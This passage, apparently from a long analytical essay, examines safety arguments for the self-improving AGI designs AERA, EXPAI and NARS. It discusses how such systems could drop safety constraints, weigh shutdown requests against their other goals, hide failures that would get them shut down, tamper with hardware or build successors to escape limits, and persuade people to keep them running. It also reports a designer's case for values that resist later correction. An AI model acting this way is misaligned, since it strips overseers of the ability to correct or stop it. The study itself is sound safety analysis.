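Nivel and colleagues say that AERA, unlike a Gödel machine, needs no protection against destructive rewriting, because it only adds and removes very small parts and never replaces itself wholesale. They allow every addition because a new model starts with low reliability, so it hardly affects the system's behaviour until evidence builds up in its favour. They allow every removal because the model being removed has already produced bad results, and because several better candidates immediately replace it.

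The argument about additions is strongest where the system already knows a lot. A new model does little harm while it has to compete with one that scores 0.82. In a situation the system has never met, there may be no such competitor, which leaves the untested model as the best one available. AERA's designers built it for those situations. A strict threshold could stop the system from acting on new models until they have a record, but the system would then be slow to act just when it needs to try something.

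The experience that justifies a removal has to happen first. That is tolerable in a greenhouse, where the result may be a hot afternoon, but much less so in a power grid, which the designers also list as an application. Nivel and colleagues concede that rewrites would be useless in an environment that was too deceptive or hostile. Steunebrink, Thórisson and Schmidhuber later tried to strengthen the case with Experience-based AI, in which changes must be small and reversible and the system goes through a tested education.

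### The three limits

An AERA system's limits are its mission, its architecture, and its resources and knowledge. The mission's goals and constraints both take the form of drives, so the system can drop a constraint when it conflicts with a goal of higher expected value. For example, growers sometimes add carbon dioxide to greenhouse air to make plants grow faster, but too much of it is dangerous to people. A designer might give the system one drive to grow tomatoes and another to keep the air safe for workers. Before AERA commits to a subgoal such as releasing more gas, it simulates the outcome. If it predicts no harm to any goal it is already pursuing, it commits. If it predicts a conflict, it compares the expected values of the two goals and drops the less valuable one.

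Under these rules, the system weighs a constraint against its other goals rather than treating it as a prohibition. If the growth goal has the higher expected value at that moment, the system releases the gas. The programmer sets the likelihood of each drive and can therefore make this outcome less probable, but the calculation also includes urgency, which changes from moment to moment.

The constraint also protects the workers only if the system predicts the danger. A prediction at the end of a chain of ten models has a likelihood of about 0.35, even if each model is quite reliable, and the executive may never process the jobs that lead to it. If the harm never appears in the simulation, the system goes ahead. When the computer is overloaded, one remedy Nivel and colleagues suggest is to raise the likelihood below which the system ignores predictions and goals. This shortens the chains further,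 so the system would look less far ahead.

AERA's structure partly enforces the architectural limit, the rule against rewriting the management of motivations. The executive's algorithms are fixed, and the system stores what it learns as models and as patterns that combine several facts. A model can produce predictions, assumptions, goals and commands, but it has no operation for overwriting the executive. It can affect the executive only through commands the executive makes available.

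Some of those commands let models change the thresholds that decide which inputs and which other models take part in reasoning. Nivel and colleagues also suggest that an overloaded system, or a second system in charge of it, might lower the priority of some drives. The drive to keep the air safe could therefore stay in memory unchanged while its influence on behaviour shrank. Nivel and colleagues require the system to be able to postpone or discard top-level objectives, because a system that is short of resources has to give something up. The rule against rewriting thus protects the content of the drives, and the procedures that handle them, more firmly than it protects each drive's influence.

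A designer who wanted a firmer limit could keep certain drives from being lowered. She would also have to keep the top-level models from being deleted for unreliability, as other models can be, because a drive has no effect on what the system learns to do unless a model ties it to an observation. If one of the system's devices could write to the system's disk, something outside AERA would have to protect the separation between learned models and the executive. Goertzel doubts that a growing system should have any immutable parts.

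Unlike the other limits, the limit on resources and knowledge exists without anyone imposing it. It restricts what an AERA system can do at any moment but only weakly limits what the system may become, because its owner can buy more computers and the system is designed to acquire more knowledge.

### Predictable results, unpredictable actions

Nivel and colleagues expect an AERA system to consistently achieve its goals within its constraints, though they do not expect anyone to predict each step it will take, because its models keep changing.

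They expect both because the executive puts the drives back into the system at regular intervals, which keeps it working towards the same ends. Its methods change, but not at random, because the system keeps a model only if its predictions come true and gives more computing time to models that bear on current goals.

The comparison also shows the promise's limits. Passengers care about more than reaching the airport, and would object if the driver went through a park, even when that was the fastest way. With AERA, the designer cannot predict how the system will treat anything they care about but did not turn into a drive. The expectation also depends on an assumption, stated by Nivel and colleagues, that the environment stays regular long enough for the system to see events recur. That is reasonable in a greenhouse, but may not be in a contest with people who adapt to the system's behaviour.

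### The interview experiments

To test the architecture, Nivel and colleagues built a prototype agent, S1, and had it learn to conduct an interview by watching people. Two people sat in front of separate screens, and each saw the other as an animated figure behind a table with objects on it. Motion sensors tracked their heads and arms. A speech recogniser turned their words into time-stamped text, and another program analysed the pitch and pauses. S1 received all of this as it happened. It then took one person's place, as interviewer or interviewee, and carried on the interview with the other.

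In the first experiment, the interviewer asked the interviewee to move coloured cubes and spheres, with instructions such as "take the cube" and "put it there". The seed contained four basic commands (move a hand, grab, release and point) and models of their effects. It also contained categories for describing what S1 observed, including an object's type and colour, each person's role, and speech. The top-level goal was to please the interviewer. Under a top-level model, this goal was achieved when the interviewer said "thank you" or asked a new question.

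S1 watched the two people for about two and a half minutes, during which they took around 17 turns. It then played both roles, and Nivel and colleagues found no errors when they reviewed the videos. Some of what S1 learned was not in the seed. It learned that it could get an object moved by asking the other person to move it, that "there" goes with a pointing gesture, and that "it" refers to whichever object the two people are dealing with at the time.

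The second experiment, which was much harder, used a conversation about recycling, with objects that included a glass bottle, an aluminium can and a newspaper. People used a vocabulary of 100 words, in sentences such as "plastic is made from petroleum", and S1 received no grammar or list of permitted sentences. The designers added models to the seed that rewarded the interviewer for getting the interviewee to speak, and the interviewee for speaking. This time S1 needed about 20 hours of observation and some 8,000 turns. Nivel and colleagues again found no errors afterwards in word order, gestures, timing or the choice of answers.

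The most interesting result came from a variation with a time limit. S1 had seen the human interviewer interrupt when time was running out. When S1 was the interviewer, the interviewee deliberately spent much longer than usual on the first questions, which S1 had never seen anyone do. S1 predicted that the interview would overrun and interrupted. It had learned more than a sequence of moves, since it interrupted in a new situation for the same reason the human had.

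Nivel and colleagues also compared the recordings using t-pattern analysis, which detects events that follow one another at similar intervals more often than chance would explain, and then larger patterns made up of smaller ones. In a simple pattern, the interviewer might ask a question, look at the table and look back before the answer begins. The same kinds of pattern occurred whether two people were talking or S1 had replaced one of them. One pattern of 49 events occurred in all three conditions (two people, S1 as interviewer and S1 as interviewee) and covered 77% of their combined length. The human pairs showed somewhat more complex patterns than the pairs with S1.

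This is good evidence that S1 learned the rhythm and structure of the conversations, but weaker evidence that it was reliable. The two people in the first experiment were developers of the system, and in the second S1 was tested with someone it had already watched. The speech recogniser in the second experiment could output only the 100 permitted words, because it otherwise made too many mistakes. The team itself inspected the recordings, which lasted tens of minutes, and counted zero errors. T-pattern analysis measures timing and order, so it cannot show whether an answer was correct.

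Observation time rose nearly 500-fold, from two and a half minutes to 20 hours, for a task that most people would call moderately harder. Nivel and colleagues attributed the increase to the far greater number of possible sentences. If they are right, the increase is not encouraging for much richer domains. They wrote that it was too early to claim that the approach would scale.

The experiments show that a system can grow a useful skill from a small seed. Their main weakness as evidence about control is that they gave S1 little opportunity to go wrong, so the limits on its growth went almost untested. AERA can observe its own reasoning and use what it learns to adjust how it runs, which is the kind of self-modification that most needs limits. The designers had implemented this ability, but S1 did not use it. The experiments also didn't put S1's drives under pressure. S1 never had to choose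 between pleasing the interviewer and respecting a constraint that stood in the way. It had no shortcut to a "thank you" that would have defeated the purpose of the interview, and no overload forced it to lower the priority of a drive. The time limit came closest to such a test, but the constraint and the goal favored the same behavior.

### Stopping a system that takes only indirect instruction

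An AERA system accepts instructions only indirectly. *Frequently Asked Questions*, on OpenAERA's website, makes the stronger claim that the processes by which the system maintains and reorganises itself "cannot be modified by anyone else but the system itself". Read literally, this would mean that nobody could repair a mistake in how the system manages its motivations, because outsiders could not modify that part and another rule forbids the system to rewrite it.

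Nivel and colleagues' description of AERA as autonomous covers how the system works when nobody interferes, but does not show that interference is impossible. AERA runs on ordinary computers, and an operator with access to them can end the program or edit its files. The architecture also allows control from outside, because one AERA system can control another by adjusting its thresholds and the priorities of its drives.

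Still, it matters whether a stop request arrives as an instruction or as an interruption. If the manager of the greenhouse tells the system to shut down, the request enters as an observation like any other. It leads to action only if some model connects it with a goal the system already has, perhaps because obeying the manager earns a reward. The system then simulates what would happen if it stopped. If it predicts that a goal with a higher expected value would fail, the rules for resolving conflicts make it drop the goal of obeying. A drive to "keep operating successfully" would compete directly with that goal.

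This is the corrigibility problem in a concrete design, and it arises only if the system has a model of what shutting down does. S1 almost certainly had no such model, because it observed nothing from which it could have learned one. A system that ran a plant for years might well acquire one, especially if it learned to model its own operation.

A designer can avoid the evaluation by building the stop into the executive or the power supply, where it does not compete with other jobs. This would work as long as none of the system's devices could interfere with the stop and the system had not learned to keep people from using it. It would also take away some of the independence that AERA's designers count as autonomy, at least when someone uses the stop. A drive to accept shutdown would be a poor substitute, because the executive would weigh it like any other drive.

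Two of AERA's designers have since put more emphasis on command. *The Holon System* (Steunebrink, Swan and Nivel, 2022) presents a different system and characterises general intelligence as "work on command". A machine that does whatever work people ask of it sounds closer to what the greenhouse manager needs, although it is harder to make a system abandon a job on command than start one. An order to start gives the system a new goal, while an order to stop may conflict with the goals it already has.

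### AERA since 2013

Work on AERA continues on a small scale. In mid-2026, OpenAERA's *Welcome to AERA* still described the system as under development at Reykjavik University and the Icelandic Institute for Intelligent Machines. The initials now also stand for Autonomous Empirical Reasoning Architecture. The European Union paid for the project that produced S1, and Cisco Systems, the network equipment company, has supported the work since 2019. Reykjavik University hosted the 2025 AGI Conference.

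Later research has mostly extended what AERA can learn. Nivel and colleagues acknowledged that S1 had trouble with hidden causes because it learned only by watching, and that it lacked the curiosity to test its guesses. A decade later, Eberding and Thórisson's *Causal reasoning over probabilistic uncertainty* (2023) described AERA as also learning through intervention, and proposed combining its causal models with probabilistic methods for handling noisy sensors and imprecise movements. Arash Sheikhlar's doctoral thesis, *Autonomous causal generalization* (2024), added a way to form hypotheses about new tasks by analogy with familiar ones, and tested it on several robot learning tasks as a proof of concept. On an undated Reykjavik University staff page, Thórisson says that he and his collaborators also use AERA to study how to teach artificial learners and how ethical values develop. He and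 others later developed a general account of cumulative learning, in which new knowledge gradually extends old knowledge. This account bears on how fast such systems might grow.

The self-monitoring that S1 left unused is now more prominent. According to OpenAERA, AERA improves its knowledge through a meta-control mechanism that receives feedback on the accuracy of its predictions. Testing the limits is therefore more pressing than it was in 2013, but the studies by Sheikhlar, Eberding and Thórisson had other aims. The newest AERA papers and theses on Thórisson's publication list, *Kristinn R Thorisson*, date from 2024, although the list may not include the latest work.

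The project still calls AERA the only implemented system for bounded recursive self-improvement. That claim is hard to maintain in 2026 unless "bounded" means bounded in AERA's particular way, because hyperagents now rewrite their own method of improvement inside sealed containers and against fixed tests. Other work in the AGI tradition has borrowed selectively from AERA. *ActPC-Chem* (2024), a design for Goertzel's open-source framework Hyperon, shares AERA's idea of small predictive pieces of code that the system treats as material to improve, but drops several of AERA's commitments about how to represent, run and learn them. It also lets rewrite rules rewrite other rewrite rules.

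## Experience-based AI: small reversible changes and a tested education

The designers' case for AERA's safety relied on details of its design, such as the small size of its models. In *Growing Recursive Self-Improvers*, three of the researchers behind AERA argued that much the same case applies to a whole class of systems, which they named experience-based AI, or EXPAI (Steunebrink, Thórisson and Schmidhuber, 2016). An EXPAI system changes itself in small steps that it can undo, and people teach and test it as it grows. AERA served as the proof of concept, and the three researchers expected better systems to replace it.

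Steunebrink knew the alternative first-hand because he had been trying to build a Gödel machine. His software platform for it, Sleight, let a program inspect and alter its own running state. It divided the computation into such small blocks that an ordinary desktop computer could pause to inspect itself about 50 million times a second. Proving things about such a program was harder because, as he told Muehlhauser (2013) in *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming*, theorem provers usually assume that what they reason about doesn't change, which is false when a prover reasons about its own changing state. He also doubted that anyone could program an "ultimate algorithm" and simply leave it to run. He thought people might have to spend a lot of time with their machines, testing them now and then as schools test children. As a hedge, he was also working on AERA.

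### Three objections to proof

A proof shows what a system will do if certain assumptions hold. Steunebrink and colleagues object that those assumptions can never be accurate and complete, because the real world is too complex and too much of it is hidden from the system. When the system meets a situation its designers did not foresee, the proof no longer applies and nobody knows what the system will do. Steunebrink and colleagues would rather have evidence that the system will keep striving for its purpose in adverse conditions, within limits that people may revise.

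Like the argument from AIKR, this counts against proofs about outcomes but not against proofs about the program itself. Steunebrink and colleagues partly concede this when they say that formal verification may suit some parts of an EXPAI system. Verification has an obvious use in their design, which depends on a controller that the system cannot modify.

They also cite the Löbian obstacle, which they say makes a proof-based system "progressively and necessarily" lose trust in its successors. "Necessarily" was too strong even in 2016, because MIRI's researchers had already found partial repairs. EXPAI avoids the obstacle because the system never tries to establish that its next version deserves trust. The people who test the system have to decide that instead.

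Their most distinctive objection is that researchers on self-improvement usually ask whether an agent can prove a proposed change beneficial, but rarely explain how the agent came up with the proposal. To find one, a proof-based system needs either very powerful axioms, which its designers would need tremendous foresight to choose, or a search that requires too much computation to finish. Nivel and colleagues had already complained that the original Gödel machine lists theorems until it happens to reach one that supports a rewrite.

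EXPAI can find candidate changes easily because it doesn't require them to be good. Any surprise leads the system to make several guesses, which it tests through experience after the changes are in place. The approach is therefore safe only to the extent that untested changes are harmless.

In a footnote to *Growing Recursive Self-Improvers*, Steunebrink and colleagues raise a worry they share with alignment researchers, that a proof-based system might optimise itself perfectly towards a flawed utility function. They write that human designers and teachers are not wise enough to get it right at the start. EXPAI therefore lets people correct mistakes by revising the goals and constraints while the system is running, and it forbids the system to modify the routines that turn goals into subgoals. A capable system might not let people make these corrections, which is the problem of corrigibility.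 The paper's main answer is to test the system early.

### One addition and the five conditions

An EXPAI system stores its knowledge in granules, which a fixed controller runs forwards and backwards, as AERA's executive runs models. The system learns by adding, deleting and compressing granules. In a 2017 talk with the same title as the 2013 AERA paper, Steunebrink says that every self-modification must be fine-grained, additive, tentative, rated over time and revertible.

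Suppose an EXPAI system runs the greenhouse. A gardener turns on the misting sprayers to wash the leaves, and the system then detects a three-degree drop in temperature that none of its granules predicted. It creates a granule linking misting to cooler air. The change is fine-grained because it links one cause to one effect, and additive because it doesn't overwrite what the system already knows about vents and heat.

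A new granule also starts with very low confidence, and EXPAI treats it more strictly than AERA's designers did in 2013. Until evidence supports the granule, the controller lets it make predictions but not subgoals. For example, the system may predict that the air will cool when the gardener mists the plants, but it cannot yet turn on the sprayers to cool the air.

Each time the gardener uses the sprayers, the system compares the granule's prediction with the thermometer reading and updates the granule's reliability rating. EXPAI does not prescribe a formula for this rating. Under AERA's formula, a granule whose n predictions have all been correct has a reliability of n/(n + 1), so three correct predictions would take it past a threshold of 0.7, while a threshold of 0.95 would require 19. If the predictions keep failing, perhaps because misting does little on humid days, the system reverts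 the change by deleting the granule.

If the granule's rating is high enough, the controller can use it. On a hot afternoon, the controller derives the subgoal of misting from the goal of 24 degrees, simulates the result to check for conflicts, as AERA does, and switches on the sprayers. A granule that stays reliable may later become part of a more general one, such as "evaporating water cools the air". The system might also compile it into native code so that it runs faster.

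Delaying the use of new knowledge in this way reduces the risk that AERA will act on an untested model because it has no better one. But if the gardener never mists the plants again, the granule never gets a rating. Steunebrink and colleagues address this by giving the system curiosity. It can set its own goals, such as turning on the sprayers to see what happens, as long as they do not conflict with the goals people gave it.

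One safety claim for experience-based AI is that the system will delete an unsupported granule before it has ever affected outward behaviour. Curiosity weakens this claim because it leads the system to run experiments, which are outward behaviour. The main check on an experiment is a simulation based on what the system already knows, but the system runs the experiment because it knows too little.

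Steunebrink and colleagues argue that these parts together will make an EXPAI system improve itself recursively. Granules determine everything the system does, so learning amounts to thorough self-modification. Curiosity and a reasonably regular world keep supplying good experience, so the modifications are improvements. Because the system always uses its best current knowledge to gather more, it also gets better at improving itself.

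The argument assumes that the world has regularities to exploit and is "not too deceptive and adversarial", especially while a teacher protects the young system. This assumption is awkward for Steunebrink and colleagues, who criticize proofs for failing in adversarial circumstances. They have replaced many detailed assumptions with a vague one, which is more likely to be true but supports a weaker conclusion. Their argument gives some reason to expect that the system will get better at meeting its requirements over time, but very little reason to expect that it will respect a particular constraint on a particular day. They agree that showing a system can improve itself is not enough, and that people must also manage its growth.

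### What reversal can undo

The system can correct a mistaken belief by deleting a granule, but only if the mechanism that deletes granules still works. Steunebrink had warned Muehlhauser that an agent that modifies its own software might disable itself and have "no way back". EXPAI lowers this risk by confining changes to granules, so a bad change cannot damage the controller.

Deleting a belief cannot undo what the system did while it held that belief. If the misting leaves the aisle wet and a worker slips and breaks a wrist, the system can stop misting but cannot reverse the injury.

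The accident would not lower the granule's rating, because the rating depends on whether predictions come true, and misting did cool the air. Steunebrink and colleagues recognise this gap. They distinguish "epistemological integrity", which means that a change does not break useful knowledge, from "action integrity", which means that it does not lead to acts that violate constraints. The five conditions mainly protect epistemological integrity. A longer trial period adds little protection against rare accidents, even if someone is watching for them. If misting injures a worker once in every 100 uses on average, there is an 83% chance that the first 19 uses will pass without an injury.

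Some changes inside the system are hard to reverse too. If the system deletes a good granule, it can recover the granule only from a copy or by learning it again. Once the system has compressed a granule into a general rule and learned other things by acting on that rule, removing the original idea may take much more than one deletion. Recent additions are therefore the easiest to reverse, because they have had the least influence.

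Today's self-modifying agents, most of which build on language models, face a similar problem. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) says they need version isolation, rollback, regression tests and evaluation on tasks held back from training. Rolling back to a complete earlier version removes whatever grew out of the mistake, but it also removes the good lessons the system has learned since, which deleting a single granule does not.

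The five conditions also do not cover other agents the system might build. Steunebrink told Muehlhauser that halting a flawed but powerful successor might be technically impossible or unethical. A system that writes such a successor and starts it on another computer has acted on the world without adding a granule to itself. The system could also tamper with its own hardware to get around a drive that its software cannot delete. *Growing Recursive Self-Improvers* acknowledges that careful implementation cannot rule this out, and relies on testing to reveal whether the system has come to value its constraints.

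### Testing whether a system understands its constraints

To follow an instruction not to harm the workers, the system must work out for itself that misting wets the aisle and that people slip on wet aisles. Steunebrink considered this the crux of safe self-improvement, and said in his 2017 talk that an AI must understand how chains of actions and events lead to violations of ethical constraints. He and his colleagues therefore proposed a "test theory", a method for measuring a system's understanding at each stage of its growth.

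They needed a definition of understanding that did not depend on human language. Thórisson, Kremelberg and colleagues (2016), in *About Understanding*, define a system's understanding of something by how complete and accurate its models are, including its models of how the parts relate to one another and to other things. To measure this, they would test four abilities. A greenhouse system that understood slippery floors could:

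- predict that misting at noon will leave the aisle wet;
- plan how to cool the air while keeping the aisle dry;
- explain that a worker fell because of the water, and not because of the radio that was playing;
- re-create the phenomenon, by giving a model of what makes any floor slippery, including one with oil on it.

Prediction is the weakest evidence of understanding, because a system can predict from correlations without knowing what causes what. Planning requires some knowledge of causes, but a system may still reach a goal through a "hack". Thórisson and colleagues therefore want all four kinds of evidence. The test theory also covers whether a system can use its knowledge flexibly. A system shows little understanding by answering yes or no when asked whether an upside-down table in a picture is a table. It shows much more by working out that it could climb on a table to reach something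 high up.

A test in this theory has consequences, pressure, a task with requirements, an agent to perform it, and a stakeholder to judge the result. Steunebrink and colleagues use "pressure" to mean that the agent can only just complete the task without violating a constraint. The constraint may belong to the test or be a lasting one, such as not harming people. In the greenhouse, the testers could jam the vents on a hot day while people work in the aisle. Misting would then be the only quick way to save the seedlings, and the testers would see whether the system lets the seedlings die rather than mist while people are there. AERA's S1 never faced such a choice. Testers would begin with cases in which failure does little harm.

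Steunebrink and colleagues would also interfere with the system, by feeding it noise or taking away computing power, and watch how its performance falls. A gradual decline gives people time to react. A robust system may be more dangerous in one respect, because it can perform well for a long time and then fail suddenly. They want such a system to detect the growing interference and report that it is becoming less confident it can meet its requirements, which they see as a way for it to earn trust.

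After a test, the stakeholder may deploy the system, teach it more, correct the requirements or scrap it. A workshop description in *AI Researcher Bas Steunebrink* (Kumar, 2016) raises a concern also held by alignment researchers, that a system may cheat by concealing failures that would get it shut down. EXPAI's answer is to test the system regularly before it becomes too powerful or capable of deception.

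### How far the test theory got

The Future of Life Institute's *Experience-based AI (EXPAI)* records a recommended grant of $196,650 from the institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. According to its summary, the project would produce a "widely applicable" method for controlling the growth of EXPAI systems. *Growing Recursive Self-Improvers* presented a framework but no experiments. According to Kumar, Steunebrink and his colleagues were still working out in October 2016 what to teach such systems, in what order, and how to test them. They had drawn up requirements for teaching ethical values but had not published them. Steunebrink had tried parts of the value-learning method on conference audiences but not on machines.

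In a follow-up paper, *Evaluation of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence*, Bieger, Thórisson and colleagues (2016) acknowledge that it is not obvious how to measure understanding. Explanation may be the hardest part, because few AI systems can explain their decisions in terms people can follow. It may also be difficult to get a system to take the test at all. A child left alone with a multiple-choice test might tick boxes to make the prettiest pattern, so the score would not show what the child knows.

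Bieger and Thórisson (2017), in *Evaluating Understanding*, came closest to a usable procedure. Their example is an electronic circuit that adds three binary digits, with delays between some of its parts. In one test of goal achievement, the system must set one point in the circuit to 1 before a deadline while keeping another at 0 throughout. It controls only two of the three inputs, so it has to watch the third and time its actions accordingly. With certain delays in the circuit, an opponent who controls the third input could make the task impossible. Bieger and Thórisson explain how to generate many such tests, but they do not report giving one to an AI system.

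The circuit's constraint is that a particular point must stay at 0, so anyone can check whether the system has violated it. Nobody can define harm to workers that exactly, and the test theory exists to deal with such inexact constraints.

In *The Pedagogical Pentagon*, Bieger, Thórisson and Steunebrink (2017) treated testing as part of a larger science of how to teach machines, but said that a full theory was far beyond the paper's scope. They noted that a learner may do badly because it lacks the skill, misunderstood the instructions or did not care to do well. The last reason is the most worrying for a test of constraints. In August 2017, Steunebrink, Thórisson, Wang and David Kremelberg organised a workshop on machine understanding alongside the AGI-17 conference. Nobody appears to have run the pressure tests on a working EXPAI system.

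The test suite for an experience-based AI has to keep growing. *Growing Recursive Self-Improvers* already called for repeated cycles of teaching and testing. *Audit the Scaffold* (2026), a paper on self-improving coding agents, gives a further reason to vary the tests: an AI that optimises against a fixed set of specifications comes to fit them too closely.

### The deadline for stable values

Steunebrink thought that an AI system's education had to finish before the system could prevent someone from pressing its off-switch, whether by force or by persuasion. He called this point the "deadline of control". In his 2017 talk, he argued that whoever controls a powerful entity must be at least as powerful, so if AI systems become significantly more powerful than people and their tools, they will have to control themselves. Their values must therefore become stable before the deadline.

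The premise is too strong as a general rule. A prison guard does not have to be stronger or cleverer than the prisoners if the walls are good, and a simple timer could cut the power to a very intelligent program. The premise is more plausible for a system that has to deal with people to be useful, because the system might persuade whoever controls the timer to leave the power on.

Understanding a constraint does not make a system obey it. A tax adviser who knows the law well can help a client comply with it or evade it. Steunebrink's *About Understanding and Values*, slides for a 2016 MIRI colloquium, describes how a constraint might become a value that the system feels bound to follow. He called this method "Bas's Super Pessimistic Value Learning Method".

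People would impose constraints during an early "sensitivity period", when the system is most open to them. The system cannot delete a constraint, so it keeps learning how the constraint applies to the world. This knowledge becomes tied to more and more of what the system knows, until changing it would create contradictions elsewhere. The constraint has then become a value. The system also needs a "meta-value", a value that its other values should persist. Once its values are stable, it should hold to them even when people accidentally or deliberately give it tasks that violate them.

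A mistaken value could become stable in the same way. Suppose the young greenhouse system learns to recognise harm by the injuries its cameras can see. It may build years of consistent knowledge on that idea of harm while a pesticide slowly damages the workers' lungs. A teacher who discovers the problem late would be trying to change a system built to resist such changes. EXPAI lets people revise mistaken requirements, but the revisions may have little effect once the values are stable.

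Alignment researchers worry about the same deadline because they also expect that a capable system could stop people from correcting it. Muehlhauser told Steunebrink in 2013 that an agent should ideally keep the same ends and constraints while it modifies itself. Bieger and colleagues cite Omohundro and Bostrom, whose work underlies the fear that a system will defend faulty goals. They conclude from this work that a sufficiently intelligent system would try to protect its goals, and they want to make sure it succeeds.

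The two approaches differ on how far people should be able to correct the system after the deadline. Corrigibility researchers want a system that still accepts correction when it is strong enough to refuse, so that people can repair mistakes they find late. Steunebrink would have the system resist some human instructions by then, which would also protect it against a thief or a careless operator. His approach requires the teachers to get the values right the first time, while corrigibility requires the people in charge to remain trustworthy. Soares and colleagues had found no design that fully achieved corrigibility. Under either approach, people would have to judge the system's values before the deadline without knowing when it will fall, because a system may become persuasive enough to protect itself before anyone notices.

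Steunebrink concluded that teachers, and the institutions that accredit and monitor them, would bear more responsibility than programmers. In his talk, he criticised a proposed principle that self-modifying AI must retain "verifiable safety of the full new system", calling the approach wrong and unsafe. He wanted to focus on how people raise the system. In his MIRI slides, he suggested that there should probably be laws on who may teach "baby AGIs", with rules for checking the test results.

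## Wang's case: goals change with experience, so safety comes from education

Steunebrink and his colleagues hoped that teachers could give a young system values that would stay stable once it became powerful. Wang also relies on teachers, but he does not believe that an intelligent system's goals can stay as they were designed. People give NARS its first goals, the system derives others from them as it runs, and the derived goals may come to influence its behaviour more than the original ones. Wang concludes that people can make such a system safer mainly by choosing what it experiences.

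### How NARS chooses among its goals

In NARS, a goal is a statement that the system tries to make true, such as "the door is open". Wang explains in *A General Theory of Intelligence* that no single action can achieve a goal like "serve people", so the system has to derive smaller goals as steps towards it. New goals keep arriving, and the system never fully achieves the old ones, so it always has more goals than it can attend to, and even unrelated goals compete for its time. Each goal has a priority, which affects how likely the system is to work on it next, and the system discards low-priority goals when it runs out of space.

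Priority determines what the system processes, while desire-value determines what it tries to bring about. *Non-Axiomatic Logic (NAL) Specification* (Wang, 2010) defines the desire-value of an event as the degree to which the event implies D, an imaginary statement that sums up all the system's current goals. The system never states D explicitly. Wang introduces it so that he can treat "this is desirable" as another belief and use the same arithmetic for desires as for facts.

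That arithmetic uses two numbers:

frequency = positive evidence / all evidence

confidence = all evidence / (all evidence + k)

The constant k is usually 1, so one unit of evidence gives a confidence of 0.5 and nine units give 0.9.

NARS does not act on a derived goal straight away, because the same action might ruin something more important. It first adds the new goal to the evidence about whether the event is desirable. Other goals may add support, or count against the event and lower its frequency. The system then works out an overall score:

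expected desirability = confidence × (frequency − 0.5) + 0.5

An event about which the system has no evidence scores 0.5, which is neutral. The system commits itself to a goal only if

plausibility × (expected desirability − 0.5) + 0.5 > threshold

Plausibility is the system's estimate of whether it has any way to achieve the goal. The threshold is above 0.5, and raising it makes the system more cautious.

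### A goal that outlives its purpose

Wang, Li and Hammer (2018) give a small example of the arithmetic in *Self in NARS, an AGI System*. They told NARS that a man called Michael had sold a car and then become rich. From this one case, the system inferred a general rule, that people who sell a car become rich, with a confidence of 0.31.

Wang's published functions reproduce that figure in two steps. Each of the two reports has a confidence of 0.9, the default for anything a user enters. Generalising from a single case gives a confidence of (0.9 × 0.9) / (0.9 × 0.9 + 1), or 0.45. Turning a one-time event into a rule for all times then lowers the confidence to 0.45 / (0.45 + 1), or 0.31.

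Wang and colleagues then gave the system the goal of being rich itself, with a frequency of 1 and a confidence of 0.9. Working backwards through its rule, it derived the goal of selling a car:

frequency = 1 × 1 = 1

confidence = 1 × 0.31 × 1 × 0.9 = 0.28

The expected desirability of selling a car is therefore 0.28 × 0.5 + 0.5, or 0.64.

Now suppose that this system manages a taxi firm and has a threshold of 0.7. A score of 0.64 is too low, even if the system is certain of finding a buyer. But it goes on to hear about two more people who sold cars and became rich, and pools the evidence:

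| Cases seen | Confidence in the rule | Confidence in the derived goal | Expected desirability | Score if plausibility is 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| 3 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.76 | 0.73 |

After three cases, the system would sell a car if it could. But it has not found a buyer, so plausibility is only 0.5. This gives a score of 0.63, and the system postpones the goal.

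Meanwhile the firm wins a contract to drive airport passengers and becomes rich. The system registers that it has achieved its original goal and sharply reduces that goal's desire-value, but not that of selling a car, which it stores separately. A month later a buyer appears, plausibility rises to 0.9 and the system sells the car. The firm is now a car short, loses the airport contract and is soon poor again. If the system had already connected the car with the contract, it would have counted the loss against the sale and might have kept the car.

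Wang calls this goal alienation. The derived goal outlived the goal it was meant to serve and then worked against it. He compares its first stage to what the psychologist Gordon Allport called "functional autonomy" in people, as when someone takes up running to lose weight and keeps running for pleasure long after losing it.

### The 2021 version

*Goal Generation and Management in NARS* (Hahm, Xu and Wang, 2021) developed this into a fuller procedure. For each event, the system keeps a table of the evidence that it should bring the event about. When it takes up a strongly desired event, it first checks whether the event has already happened. If it hasn't, and the event is an action the system can perform, the system acts immediately. If the event is not such an action, the system looks for beliefs about what might lead to it and derives new goals from them. The new goals can be educated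 guesses, because NARS may use analogy or generalise from a few cases, whereas most planning systems use only deduction.

Hahm and colleagues also simplified the commitment rule to compare only expected desirability with the threshold. Under their rule, the taxi system would have tried to sell the car as soon as it heard about the second case. Their threshold is constant, though they suggest that later versions could vary it with the context. The 2018 design already did something similar by lowering the confidence needed for a decision in "emotional" situations, those about which the system has strong desires, so that it could react quickly. Such a system commits most easily in emergencies, when a mistake may do the most harm.

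One of their examples is a car controlled by NARS that has two goals, driving forward and not hitting pedestrians. When a pedestrian appears in front of the car, the second goal supplies evidence for braking and against driving on, so the car brakes. This is the right result, but it depends on the desire-values at that moment, because NARS has no supreme goal and its design doesn't permanently rank avoiding pedestrians above driving forward.

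Hahm and colleagues say that over a very long life the system may stop desiring the goals it started with, and they suggest that people could re-enter these goals from time to time. AERA's executive similarly puts the drives back into the system at regular intervals. Re-entering the goal of sparing pedestrians would keep it from fading, but would not remove a derived goal that had begun to conflict with it.

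### Why Wang thinks alienation is inevitable

Wang's argument, mostly from *A General Theory of Intelligence*, runs as follows:

1. Under AIKR, an intelligent system never has enough knowledge or resources.
2. It cannot achieve a complex goal in one step, so it derives further goals from what it believes. Its beliefs summarise past experience and may be wrong.
3. A derived goal may therefore fail to serve its parent, or even make the parent impossible to achieve.
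4. The system cannot afford to remember how it derived every goal and to take this into account each time it works on one. It has to treat derived goals as independent.
5. Nor can it safely drop a derived goal when the parent is achieved or abandoned, because other goals may need it, or the parent may return.
6. Some derived goals will therefore outlive their parents, and some will work against them.
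7. A designer could prevent this by allowing only derived goals that the system can prove consistent with the original ones. Such a system would do only what its users literally asked, as a conventional program does.
8. To ban goal alienation is therefore to ban intelligence.

Wang does not regard alienation simply as a fault. He thinks it explains why people enjoy music and games, whatever purpose these once served, and why many outstanding scientists and athletes love their work or sport more than the money or fame it brings. But the owner of a taxi firm may not want her software to acquire the goal of selling cars.

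### Could a system remember where its goals came from?

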